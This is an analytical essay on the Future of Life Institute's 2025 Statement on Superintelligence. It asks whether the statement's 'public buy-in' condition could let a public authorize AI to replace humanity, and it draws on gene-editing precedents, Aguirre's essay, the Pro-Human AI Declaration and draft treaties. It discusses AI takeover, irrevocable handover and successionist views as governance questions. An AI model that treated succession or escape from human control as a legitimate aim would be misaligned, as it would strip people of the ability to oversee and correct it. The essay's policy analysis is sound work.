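# Public consent as a condition for superintelligence, and whether a public could authorize AI to replace humanity

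## The proposals and the question they raise

The Statement on Superintelligence is a short public appeal for a ban on building AI that would outperform every human at nearly every mental task. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, organized the appeal and released it on October 22, 2025. The signatories name two conditions for lifting the ban, one about what scientists believe and one about what the public supports. The second condition raises a question that is not spelled out in the text. If public support can help lift the ban, how far does the public's authority extend, and could it include letting AI replace humanity?

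### The 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute's 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, not lifted before there is" both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (the scientific condition) and "strong public buy-in" (the public condition). It sets no date and names no body to decide when either condition holds.

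In a paragraph above the statement, the institute grants that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity. It distinguishes these tools from the AI that many leading companies say they want to build within a decade, which "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute worries that people could lose their economic usefulness, power, freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, and it also lists risks to national security and possible human extinction. The stated purpose of the appeal is to create "common knowledge" of the opposition, so that people who oppose a rush to superintelligence also know how many others do.

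Descriptions of superintelligence vary. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, the institute's launch release (dated later on its website), defines it as AI able to outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a lower bar than the "essentially all" in the context paragraph. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI labs*, described a technology that could exceed the intelligence of all of humanity, which sounds like a higher bar. The difference affects what a public would be supporting, because a system that outperforms people at most tasks may still need them for the rest, while one that outperforms them at essentially all tasks would not. The statement should be judged by the context paragraph's definition because it appears on the page that people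 signed.

The press coverage dwelt on who had signed. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, computer science's top prize, appear alongside Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed, and so did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Others on the list include:

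- Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff
- Mary Robinson, the former Irish president
- Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI
- the evangelical leaders Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore
- the Duke and Duchess of Sussex

The signatories include AI company executives such as Emad Mostaque, as well as researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reports that the organizers included Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck to try to reach Trump's political movement. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the institute's president, said he had also written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers but had not expected them to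 sign.

A copy of the statement's site from July 26, 2026 shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition on the campaign site Ekō. Secondary counts conflict with this, and even the Future of Life Institute's index of its open letters gave 134,015 a month earlier, so one of the counters is probably stale or counts something different. Either figure is large for an open letter but a tiny share of a national public. The signatures also show opposition under present conditions, but not how signatories would vote if scientists came to agree that superintelligence was safe.

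The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported that early critics, including the policy writer Dean Ball, objected to the lack of detail on how to carry out a moratorium and to the difficulty of doing so. The blogger Scott Alexander and others answered that a statement of consensus gives people a reason to work out the details. That seems a fair answer about enforcement, but it works less well for the condition of public support. Until somebody settles whose support counts, how strong it must be and how to establish it, it is unclear what the signatories have asked for.

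In a comment that Hardin includes in the release, Russell calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. This fits the scientific condition well, but it shows how easily the public condition is overlooked. A safety requirement can be met without public support, just as a bridge that meets the engineering code is safe whether or not the town likes it. By adding the public condition, the drafters allowed for the public to refuse a technology that experts consider safe. They also left open the possibility that the public would one day support it.

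The Future of Life Institute's earlier appeal, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It did not make resumption depend on public support, but it did ask whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and said that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders".

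So by 2023 the institute was already treating replacement as something to be decided. The letter ruled out one group as the decider but named no other. The 2025 statement comes closer to naming one, and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the statement's two conditions almost word for word.

### Four outcomes that "replacement" can mean

People use "replacement" for very different outcomes. The outcomes vary in who holds power at the end, whether anyone can take it back, and whether people still exist.

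1. Controllable superintelligence used as a tool. People build a system that outperforms them at essentially every cognitive task, and they go on directing it. The system may take over a great many jobs, but people still decide what happens.
2. A revocable handover. People deliberately transfer governing authority to AI, for example over budgets, courts or defence, and keep a working power to take that authority back.
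3. An irrevocable handover with humans surviving. People make the same transfer with no way to undo it. They may live long and comfortable lives afterwards, under arrangements that they can no longer change.
4. Human extinction with AI heirs. No humans remain, and AI systems carry on and determine the future. Killing is one route to this outcome. Another is a last generation that chooses to have no children.

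Outcomes 3 and 4 together make up AI succession, in which AI systems replace humanity as the beings that determine the future, whether or not humans survive. Outcome 2 is a handover without succession, because people keep the final say. In ordinary use, the word "handover" does not show whether succession is involved. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns 'Superintelligence Is Arriving'*, published by Common Dreams, quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as writing on social media that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". A reader could take that as a rejection of outcome 3 alone or of both outcomes 2 and 3.

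The line between outcomes 2 and 3 is also the hardest to draw in practice, because the power to revoke depends on ability as much as on law. A country might let AI run its electricity grid and its army under a statute that allows parliament to cancel the arrangement at any time. If nobody in the country knew how to run either one thirty years later, the statute would still be in force, but parliament could no longer use it. Voters who approved outcome 2 would then be living in outcome 3 without having been asked about the change.

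Outcome 4 needs a similar caution. The institute's phrase "potential human extinction" covers both a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value behind and one that leaves capable AI systems in charge. Only the second is succession, which some people find far less bad than the first and a few welcome. Successionists hold that replacing humanity with suitable AI would be acceptable or good. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls those who advocate such replacement part of "an influential fringe".

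Any of the last three outcomes could also happen without anyone choosing it, through an accident, a race between companies or a slow loss of competence. Most of the worries in the context paragraph are of this kind. Consent has little to do with them, because a public that loses control by accident hasn't agreed to anything. The harder case is a deliberate proposal for outcome 3 or 4 that the public approves.

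### Buy-in, opinion, consent and authorization

The effect of consent would depend on what kind of consent it is. Fluoride is an everyday comparison. Dentists put it on teeth to prevent decay, and some towns add it to the drinking water.

Suppose a pollster calls the residents of a town and finds that 70 percent of them like the idea of fluoride. The pollster has learned their opinion, but nobody has gained permission to do anything.

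A dentist who wants to paint fluoride on a patient's teeth needs that patient's consent. The consent is valid if the patient is competent, understands what the dentist proposes and is free to refuse. Valid consent permits an act that would otherwise wrong the patient. It applies only to the patient who gives it, so the dentist cannot override a refusal by citing a poll.

A town council cannot fluoridate the water only for residents who consent, because everyone drinks from the same pipes. If it holds a referendum and 60 percent vote in favour, the result is an authorization, a collective decision by vote or another procedure that is meant to make an act permissible. The council may then fluoridate the water of the 40 percent who voted against. The case for doing so without their permission rests on the fairness of the procedure and on the town's right to decide the matter at all. The procedure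 would be unfair if the council had kept half the residents off the electoral roll. The question might also lie outside what a town may settle by voting. It is not obvious that a majority entitled to fluoridate the water may also order the removal of a neighbour's healthy teeth.

Buy-in is the loosest of the four. Residents have bought in if they drink the tap water, pay the bill without much complaint and keep the councillors in office. This can happen without a vote, and a vote doesn't guarantee that it will last. A council might also narrowly win its referendum and find that half the town has switched to bottled water.

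The drafters chose the loosest term, "buy-in", for their second condition, and the institute's launch material switches between it and the others. Hardin writes that superintelligence lacks public buy-in "according to a new poll", which makes opinion the measure of buy-in. Further down, companies are criticized for pressing ahead without "broad public consent". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, says in the same release that AI developers have not been "asking humanity if this is OK" and that the institute has now done so. The institute asked through a national poll in the United States. Such a poll can be good evidence of American opinion, but it did not cover most of humanity, and its respondents were not making a decision.

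This does little harm in a press release against superintelligence, because a public that dislikes a project has neither bought into it nor authorized it, and the answer is no under all four terms. When the answer is yes, the terms are no longer interchangeable. A favourable poll would not amount to a referendum, and a referendum would not supply the consent of those who voted against. These differences matter more further down the list of outcomes. A public that supports outcome 1 and later regrets it can change course. After outcome 3 it can regret the choice but not reverse it, and after outcome 4 there is no public left.

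The first question is whether the public condition implies that a willing public could authorize outcomes 3 and 4. That depends partly on whether a condition for lifting a ban, as worded, also permits what comes after the ban, and partly on whether a public's agreement could ever make such an act ethically permissible. The second question is whether the people behind the proposals accept that a public could authorize these outcomes.

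What a statement implies and what its signatories believe are separate questions, because people can sign a statement that implies more or less than they believe. Someone who rejects AI replacing humanity under any circumstances may have signed a text that leaves it open to a vote, and someone who thinks a free people can do as it likes with its own future may have signed a text that forbids it.

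## What the wording implies about authorizing replacement

### The logic of "not lifted before"

The 2025 statement is short enough to write as a formula. Let L stand for lifting the ban, S for the scientific condition and B for the public condition. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's appeal want a prohibition "not lifted before there is" both S and B, which comes to:

L → (S ∧ B)

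Under the statement, the ban can end only if there is both broad agreement among scientists and strong public support, so neither is enough alone. Meeting both conditions doesn't require the ban to end. A government could then lift it or keep it for another decade, and either choice would be consistent with the statement.

An instruction to lift the ban would need the converse, (S ∧ B) → L, which the signatories did not write. The formula also has no term for right and wrong, so anyone who concludes from it that building superintelligence would be morally permissible needs an extra premise, such as that anything both safe and popular is permissible, and has to defend that premise on other grounds.

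A reader could take the two conditions in any of three ways:

- On the requirement reading, both conditions are necessary. The ban may not end without them, and their arrival settles nothing else.
- On the trigger reading, they are together sufficient to end the ban. Once both hold, the prohibition must go.
- On the moral reading, they together make it right to build superintelligence.

The words themselves support only the requirement reading, whatever the drafters say they meant. Many people will still hear the trigger reading because of how such sentences work in ordinary talk. Suppose a mother tells her son that he isn't taking the car before he has passed his test and she has replaced the brakes. Both things happen, and she still refuses. He will feel cheated, with some reason, because he would have expected her to mention any other conditions, and there was little point in naming two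 if meeting them would change nothing. But she hasn't contradicted herself, because she never promised that he could take the car as soon as both conditions were met. He inferred that promise from the requirement she stated. She would be going back on her word if she gave him the keys with the old brakes still in.

The same inference is weaker for the 2025 statement. A 30-word appeal has no room for a full list of conditions, so the lack of a third is poor evidence that the drafters wanted only two.

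Early readers interpreted the clause differently in the exchanges collected in Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball paraphrased it as "until proven safe" and objected that he could not see how existing research could continue under such a rule. He added that he would have "remained silent" about a statement that "we shouldn't do this ever". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, guessed that the drafters meant the clause as a compromise to appeal to people like Ball. A commenter under the post doubted that any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions, and saw the clause as an excuse to hold AI back "more or less forever". Kokotajlo and the commenter could both be right, since a condition can be a sincere concession and still be very hard to meet.

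### Building superintelligence and replacing humanity

Even on the trigger reading, a public that supports lifting the prohibition has approved only what the prohibition covers, "the development of superintelligence". Similarly, a city that ends its ban on casinos hasn't decided to bet the teachers' pension fund at one. A plan to give a superintelligence permanent authority over courts and armies would be a separate proposal, subject to whatever constitution and criminal law were still in force.

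Because of this narrow scope, a ban on development does not forbid a handover, just as lifting the ban does not permit one. People could hand authority to systems short of superintelligence while the ban was in force. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that humanity can lose varying degrees of control through AI behaviour "far below the level of superintelligence". If that is right, a country could drift into an irrevocable handover (outcome 3) without anyone breaking the rule the signatories ask for.

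If nobody could control a superintelligence once it existed, permission to build it would in effect be permission for it to replace humanity. Whether the ban could end in that case depends on the scientific condition.

### What "controllably" rules out

Scientists have to agree that the development of superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". This condition seems to cover the resulting system as well as the project that builds it, because the context paragraph lists loss of control among the concerns behind the appeal. Read very literally, the adverbs describe only the project, so a laboratory could meet the condition by running an orderly project to build something that nobody could control, which would do nothing about that concern.

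Suppose a government wants to build a superintelligence and give it permanent power, and 95 percent of the public supports this.

1. If the plan works, people will be unable to direct the system or to take power back from it.
2. A system that people can neither direct nor overrule is not under human control.
3. Scientists who understand the plan therefore cannot agree that it will be done controllably, so S is false.
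4. Lifting the ban requires S, so the ban stays.

The scientific condition requires superintelligence to stay under human control, and a system under human control is not a successor. The condition therefore blocks both forms of AI succession at the start, regardless of how much public support they have. Under the statement's wording, the public can refuse superintelligence but cannot choose replacement as the purpose of building it.

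The word "safely" might not rule out replacement on its own. Some would call a comfortable life under an irremovable AI government safe, and a last generation that chose to have no children might suffer no physical harm. On a narrow view of safety, both plans are ruled out only because they are not controllable.

A revocable handover (outcome 2) can pass, and Chin and colleagues' definition of control helps explain why. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to reset goals later. They also hold that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. Under an irrevocable handover, people might still choose their jobs and friends, but they could not revise the arrangement they lived under, so they would have lost control at the level that matters for succession. Under a revocable handover, they would keep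 that control, provided the power to revoke still worked in practice.

### Gaps in the block

The block applies only when the ban ends, so people could still give up control later. Suppose scientists agree, correctly, that a certain system will follow human instructions. The public supports building it, and the ban ends. Twenty years later, voters instruct the system to take over for good and to ignore any later order to step down. The statement doesn't apply to this vote, because the ban will have already ended.

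Scientists who expected such a vote could arguably still say that development "will be done controllably", because their expertise is in whether people can keep control of a system, not in whether they will always want to. A defender of the block might object that the phrase is a forecast, which these scientists could not honestly make, but it would be odd to ask them to withhold a technical finding because of how an electorate might vote a generation later. Controllability may even make deliberate succession easier to arrange, since a system that obeys people could also obey an order to replace them.

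"Controllably" also doesn't specify who would be in control. Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to someone, so one group can have control of a situation while another has lost it. A superintelligence that obeyed only one company's board would be controllable in the technical sense, though almost everyone else would have lost control. If the board favoured succession, it could order the system to carry it out without asking anyone else. The public condition offers some protection, because people might refuse to support a system controlled by so few people. But it requires public support only for building the system, and gives the public no say in how it is run.

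If a legislature adopted the signatories' rule, a later public could also have the scientific condition repealed, so that public support alone would be enough to lift the ban. That would go against what the signatories asked for, but the statement includes no way to bind people who no longer agree with it. Adopting the rule as a constitutional amendment would make repeal slower but still possible. Anyone who thinks the public should never be able to repeal the condition needs a moral argument, perhaps one based on irreversibility, that the statement does not supply.

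AI could also take over by accident, even if nobody changes the rules or their mind. The scientific condition depends on what scientists believe, and a broad consensus can be wrong, so this could happen after the ban ends with both conditions met.

The table applies both conditions to each of the four outcomes. The fourth column covers an outcome that is the stated plan while the ban is in force, and the last column covers one that people choose after the ban has ended.

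| Outcome | Scientific condition | Public condition | Planned before the ban ends | Chosen after the ban ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Controllable superintelligence used as a tool | Can hold | Can hold | Ban may end, but need not | Within what lifting the ban permits |
| 2. Revocable handover | Can hold if people can really take power back | Can hold | Ban may end; the handover needs its own decision | Outside the statement |
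| 3. Irrevocable handover with humans surviving | Fails | Can hold, but makes no difference | Ban stays | Outside the statement |
| 4. Human extinction with AI heirs | Fails | Can hold, but makes no difference | Ban stays | Outside the statement |

Public support can decide whether people may build a superintelligent tool or a system meant for a revocable handover. Whether it can also decide on succession, in which AI replaces humanity, depends on when people make the choice.

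### The germline-editing precedent

Scientists have already set a two-part condition of this kind for another technology, germline editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that later generations inherit the change. In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held the International Summit on Human Gene Editing. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the summit's organizing committee judged that clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had resolved the relevant questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The committee also required regulatory oversight and wanted the question revisited regularly.

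The committee's condition was structured much like the one in the 2025 statement, but it restricted clinical use and let laboratory research continue, whereas the 2025 signatories want to restrict development. The committee also required consensus on the particular application, so agreement to correct a gene for heart disease would not have covered edits to make children taller. A similar rule for AI would demand a new consensus for each proposed handover, a requirement the 2025 statement lacks.

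The committee did not define consensus, but one of its 12 members, the philosopher Françoise Baylis, later considered what it might mean. In *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus* (2017), she discussed Quaker meetings, where a decision can stand without every member fully agreeing to it, and a Navajo practice of discussing an issue until everyone agrees or the opponents no longer think it worthwhile to press their view. Her later book, as the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Editing the Human Genome* (2020) describes it, proposes a test that requires more than a majority but less than unanimity. Dissenters must recognise that others have heard them adequately, and must be able to stop opposing the decision without feeling morally compromised. That is more demanding than "buy-in", and AI succession would have great trouble passing it, because somebody who thinks humanity should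 continue could hardly stop opposing its end with a clear conscience.

Fourteen months after the summit, a committee set up by two of the host academies relaxed the consensus condition in the National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017). The committee concluded that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" after much more research, for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. It listed ten criteria, including the absence of reasonable alternatives, a restriction to serious diseases and plans to follow up several generations. It replaced the summit's call for societal consensus with a call for "broad ongoing participation and input by the public". This is a weaker demand, because people can participate in a discussion and still lose the argument.

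Baylis called the report an about-face. In her account, the summit had wanted people to discuss whether germline editing was acceptable at all. The 2017 committee had answered that question for therapy, which removed the public's power to refuse all germline editing. It left the public to discuss enhancement, meaning edits that go beyond preventing or treating disease. The committee advised against enhancement for the time being and wanted public discussion first.

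Other critics described the change in terms that fit the formula for the 2025 statement. In September 2017 the German Ethics Council's *Germline intervention in the human embryo* identified a "subtle" but important shift, from not allowing germline editing as long as the risks were unclear to allowing it if scientists could assess them more reliably. Braun and Meacham (2019), in *The trust game*, saw a move from forbidding editing until criteria are met to permitting it if they are met, and added that nobody had yet agreed on the criteria. If C means that the criteria are met and P means that editing is permitted, P → C became C → P, so the criteria changed from a necessary condition to a sufficient one.

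The critics somewhat overstated the change in wording. The 2017 committee wrote that trials "should be permitted only if" the safeguards were in place, which still states a necessary condition. It even remarked that opponents might find the criteria strict enough to prevent every trial. Careful readers took this "only if" to mean "if", and they had some reason to, because the committee had also supported trials in principle and dropped the demand for consensus. The episode is good evidence that experts can discard a public condition within little more than a year, but much weaker evidence about what a willing public could authorize, because no such public had come forward.

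A call for consensus came again in March 2019, four months after the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. In *Nature*, the geneticist Eric Lander and others proposed a global moratorium of about five years on clinical germline editing. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later*, each nation would voluntarily commit not to approve any clinical use unless it had given public notice, consulted other countries, justified the application and established broad societal consensus in favour. Any country considering clinical use would hold two years of debate. European Scientist's *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable gene editing* describes the consensus condition as applying irrespective of all the others.

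Lander and his co-authors restored consensus as a necessary condition, but they let each country judge whether it had reached consensus. Lander told Time that "each nation might choose to make different decisions". On the day of publication, the presidents of the two American academies behind the 2017 report and the president of Britain's Royal Society responded in the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019), where they recognised a need for broad societal consensus "before making any decisions".

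Some critics of the consensus condition read it as a veto. Carolyn Riley Chapman, a bioethics researcher at New York University, argued in The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don't Expect 'Broad Societal Consensus'* that people disagree too deeply about embryos, disability and equality ever to reach consensus. Macintosh (2022), in *Heritable genome editing and cognitive biases*, also rejected consensus as the standard for proceeding. If consensus is both necessary and unattainable, a moratorium never ends. The commenter made the same complaint about the superintelligence statement.

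Baylis replied to Chapman that societies have reached such agreement before, citing the 14-day limit on embryo research. She conceded that any consensus is fragile and that a new event or belief could force people to renegotiate it. The 2025 statement requires public support when the ban ends, but it has no provision for restoring the ban if that support later collapses.

Opponents of germline editing had the opposite worry, that the moratorium would slowly lead to permission. Stop Designer Babies, a British campaign, called it "part of a technocratic procedure for manipulating public opinion" that would end in approval. The theologian Hille Haker thought this moratorium stated its outcome in advance, which she said a moratorium should not do. She also feared that public opinion would replace ethical discussion. Stuart Newman, a developmental biologist, expected the proposed framework to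 produce a consensus to proceed with something that "should never be undertaken".

Newman could object to the moratorium without misreading it, because even a demanding exit clause leaves open the possibility of lifting the ban. People who oppose lifting it under any conditions have a reason to reject such a clause. A post on the BMJ's blog site took a middle position, calling broad societal consensus "a necessary, but not sufficient, condition" for going ahead with research on heritable editing. A similar phrase in the 2025 statement would have ruled out the trigger reading.

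## What the authors and signatories say about replacement

The 2025 statement does not cover what people choose after the ban ends, and a signature doesn't show what the signatory thinks about that choice. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute discussed that choice in an essay seven months before the statement appeared.

### Aguirre's essay

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre urges governments to "close the Gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable humans. He would still allow "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it lacks that full combination and people can control it. To prevent AGI and superintelligence, he proposes strict legal liability, licensing and hard caps on computation. His worked example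 limits training to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and running a system to 10²⁰ operations per second.

He objects to replacement even if a superhuman AI treats people well, because "the future would belong to it, not us", and the human era would be over. By that standard, a comfortable life under an AI government that nobody could remove would still be a loss. He writes that humanity can "decide not to build our replacement".

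Yet he does not rule out replacement permanently. Under the heading "What then?", he writes that once the caps have given people time, they might build a controllable AGI, if possible. Or they might decide that "running the world is better left to the machines", if they became convinced that the machines would do it better and treat people well. He wants people to make such decisions with a deep scientific understanding of AI and after an inclusive worldwide discussion, whereas most of humanity is now uninvolved and unaware.

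In the executive summary, he similarly writes that people may eventually choose "more sovereign" systems that are less like tools and, he hopes, "more like wise and powerful benefactors". He calls this decision "momentous and irreversible" and wants humanity as a whole to make it deliberately. He returns to the idea twice more. The chapter on Tool AI opens by supposing that people have chosen not to let machines supplant humanity "at least for a while!", and on the last page he writes that the option of going further remains open, given strong safety guarantees and a global dialogue.

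Controllable AGI fits outcome 1, superintelligence used as a tool. Aguirre clearly also has in mind an irrevocable handover (outcome 3), in which a sovereign system runs the world after an irreversible decision. He doesn't discuss a revocable handover separately, but if he would let humanity make the irreversible choice, he could hardly deny it the reversible one. Human extinction with AI heirs (outcome 4) seems to fall outside what he allows, since machines can treat people well only while there are people. His words don't strictly exclude it, because a last generation could live very well while choosing to have no children. But nothing in the essay suggests he had this in mind, and he cites the extinction of the Neanderthals as a warning.

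Aguirre seems to accept that humanity has the authority to choose an irrevocable handover, though he doesn't say that the choice would be wise. On its own, "we may decide" could be a prediction rather than a grant of permission. But he goes on to describe how people should make the decision, and writers don't usually set out a fair procedure for a choice that they think nobody is entitled to make. For example, nobody proposes that a country should bring back slavery only after an inclusive discussion.

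He is much less clear about what would count as humanity choosing. "Humanity as a whole" suggests that everyone shares in the decision, but a worldwide discussion can include everyone and still leave the decision to a few governments. In his worked example, an international agency sets the caps after talks with the countries in the agreement and could raise them if it judged that safe. The example includes no vote or other test of public support.

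The essay is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 statement. Aguirre would let people hand over the world if they could do so safely, but the signatories also ask for superintelligence to be controllable. He thinks there is "no meaningful way" for people to control a superhuman AI that keeps improving itself. If he is right, scientists could never honestly agree that such a system would be controllable, so the conditions for lifting the ban would never be met. Humanity could then have his sovereign benefactors only by repealing the ban that his institute asked for.

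His public comments since then have been sterner. At the launch of the statement, as Hardin reports, he said that racing towards AI "designed to replace people" was out of step with what the public wants, what scientists think is safe and what religious leaders feel is right. A change in public opinion would resolve only the first of these objections. But he was criticizing a race between companies, which the essay also condemns, so he was not withdrawing what he had allowed earlier.

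### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* addresses the matter more directly than the statement does. Hardin (2026) reports in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that a coalition of faith groups, unions, conservative media voices and progressive organizations wrote it over several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. More than 900 individuals and 313 organizations have signed its 33 principles, including Bengio, Bannon, Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind.

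The superintelligence principle in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* keeps both of the statement's conditions but loosens them slightly in two ways. The 2025 statement requires agreement that superintelligence "will be done" safely and controllably, while the declaration requires only agreement that it "can be". Scientists could agree that safe development is possible and still expect a particular company to fail at it. The declaration also calls for a prohibition "until" the conditions are met, whereas the statement calls for one "not lifted before" they are. "Until" more strongly suggests the trigger reading, on which the ban must end once the conditions are met.

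Taken alone, this principle would give a willing public somewhat more latitude than the statement does, but the coalition's other principles remove that latitude and make no exception for public consent. Under the heading "Human Control Is Non-Negotiable", the coalition declares that humanity "must remain in control". It wants people to have both the authority and the capacity to override AI systems, and operators to be able to shut down powerful ones promptly. Another principle forbids AI development that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future", which both an irrevocable handover and extinction would do.

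These principles limit what public support could authorize without contradicting the requirement for it. Under the Declaration, strong public buy-in is necessary but not sufficient, so a plan that had it could still fail because it locked people in. The coalition writes elsewhere that decisions about AI's role in transforming society also "require" democratic support.

The coalition says that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". This comes straight after the demand that humanity remain in control, so it more naturally covers the many kinds of delegation that leave people in charge, though it could be read as allowing a willing public to delegate all decisions for ever. Voters who approved a permanent handover would be exercising their agency when they voted, but they would be giving up their agency afterwards, which the principle on lock-in protects.

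The same principle also says that AI development must not severely limit humanity's future options. A successionist could try to use this against the coalition by arguing that refusing ever to build a successor removes an option. But the option remains, because humanity can reverse the refusal in any later year, unlike a handover.

In another principle, the coalition opposes legal personhood for AI and the design of systems that would deserve it. This bears on extinction with AI heirs because people who would welcome them often picture beings whose lives matter in their own right. If developers followed the Declaration, they would never deliberately build beings like that, so a public that wanted worthy heirs would have none to choose from.

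Like the statement, the Declaration cannot bind a later majority that disagrees with it, even though its signatories consider human control "non-negotiable". The institute promoted the principles partly by reporting how popular they were with Americans. That is a good way to persuade politicians, but popularity is an awkward argument for a principle meant to hold whatever the public wants.

Aguirre welcomed the Declaration as a future "North Star" for the movement, even though it rules out an irreversible decision that his essay had left to humanity. He may have changed his mind, accepted a stricter text to hold the coalition together, or read the lock-in principle as directed at outcomes that nobody chose. His comment at the launch was about harm to children, lost jobs and concentrated power, and does not show which explanation is right.

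The endorsers also mean different things by replacement. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, attached its own statement, which supports the "spirit" of the principles and is mostly about workers. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". A government could do much to satisfy the unions with labour law and a share of the profits, but it is hard to see what it could offer Toscano short of abandoning the project.

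### Comments by people who signed

None of the comments from signatories in Hardin's launch release says whether a public could authorize replacement. A few come near the subject.

Prince Harry said that the future of AI should "serve humanity, not replace it", and added that there is no second chance. He clearly rejects replacement, although he could have meant replacement at work as well as replacement of the species. His statement is about what AI should be for, and it leaves open who may decide. Someone can think that leaving a trading bloc would be a disaster and still accept that voters may choose to leave. Harry could likewise oppose AI succession but accept that the public may choose it, or he could think that no vote would make it acceptable.

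Johnnie Moore, the evangelical leader, called the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Public support does not usually make an immoral act moral, so his comment suggests he may think a vote could not authorize replacement. But he was speaking of machines "that nobody knows how to control", and his moral objection might weaken if somebody learned how. He also signed a statement that sets conditions for ending the ban.

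Two other signatories focused only on control. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could not understand or control. On his definition, the scientific condition can never be met, so public support would never matter. Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior director at the US National Security Council, said that nobody should release such technology until its developers know that it cannot escape human control. He did not mention the public. Both comments are hard to reconcile with a deliberate handover, though neither man was asked about one.

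Bengio's comment follows the structure of the statement most closely. He spoke of how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which treats it as something people might one day build. He said scientists would first have to learn how to design systems that cannot harm people, and the public would need "a much stronger say" in decisions about the collective future. Such systems could not wipe people out, but whether they could govern people permanently depends on whether losing self-government counts as harm when people have asked for it, which Bengio did not address.

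Russell's description of the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures does not settle the question either. He justified the requirement by the chance that superintelligence will cause human extinction, which is a worry about an accident, and adequate safety measures do not resolve what to do about people who want a successor. Russell and Bengio both later endorsed the Declaration, as Moore did, including its principle against irreversible loss of agency. This is better evidence of where the two stand, but it is still weaker than a direct answer, because someone can endorse 33 principles without being ready to defend each of them in a hard case.

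Hinton signed the 2025 statement, but the release carries no comment from him, and his signature fits either answer.

Tegmark is president of the institute, so he is an organizer as well as a signatory. At the launch he said that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" and that experts want to ban it. This argument relies on what people want now, and it doesn't show what he would say if they changed their minds. His book *Life 3.0* (2017) had described a dozen possible futures with advanced AI. In one, called "descendants", AI replaces humans but gives them a graceful exit, and they come to regard it as a worthy heir. He offered the futures for comparison, so including this one was not a recommendation, but it shows that he had considered willing replacement well before the statement.

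Some signatories describe the statement in stronger terms than it uses. In a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, one of them says it is common sense to prevent the development of superintelligence "outright", and that this is why they joined Hinton, Bengio and others in signing. The statement itself would allow the ban to end if certain conditions were met. Those conditions are so far from being met that the difference may hardly matter today to someone worried about extinction.

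### Public support in the draft laws

The main attempts since October 2025 to draft the appeal into law leave out its condition of public consent.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) quote both of the statement's conditions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and offer their text as an example of how such a prohibition could work. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the cap in Aguirre's example, and monitors runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The coalition also tracks AI chips and restricts research, and the halt could last for decades.

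For lifting the restrictions, they suggest these conditions:

- a field of alignment research (work on getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) with a record of success over several years
- an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a cautious development project under global monitoring

They add that world leaders may also want solutions to problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. Their list covers the scientific condition in some detail but does not include public support. They say the details are open to debate, so the omission is not an argument against asking the public.

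The coalition's decision-making would leave little room for the public. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives authority to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China, and takes new steps only when its members agree. Other countries could join later or attend discussions by invitation. Until their countries joined, people in India or Brazil would have no vote, even through their governments, on when the restrictions ended. Scher and colleagues also accept that leaders might abandon the agreement if they feared that a secret project was about to succeed. That would end the ban without scientific agreement or public support.

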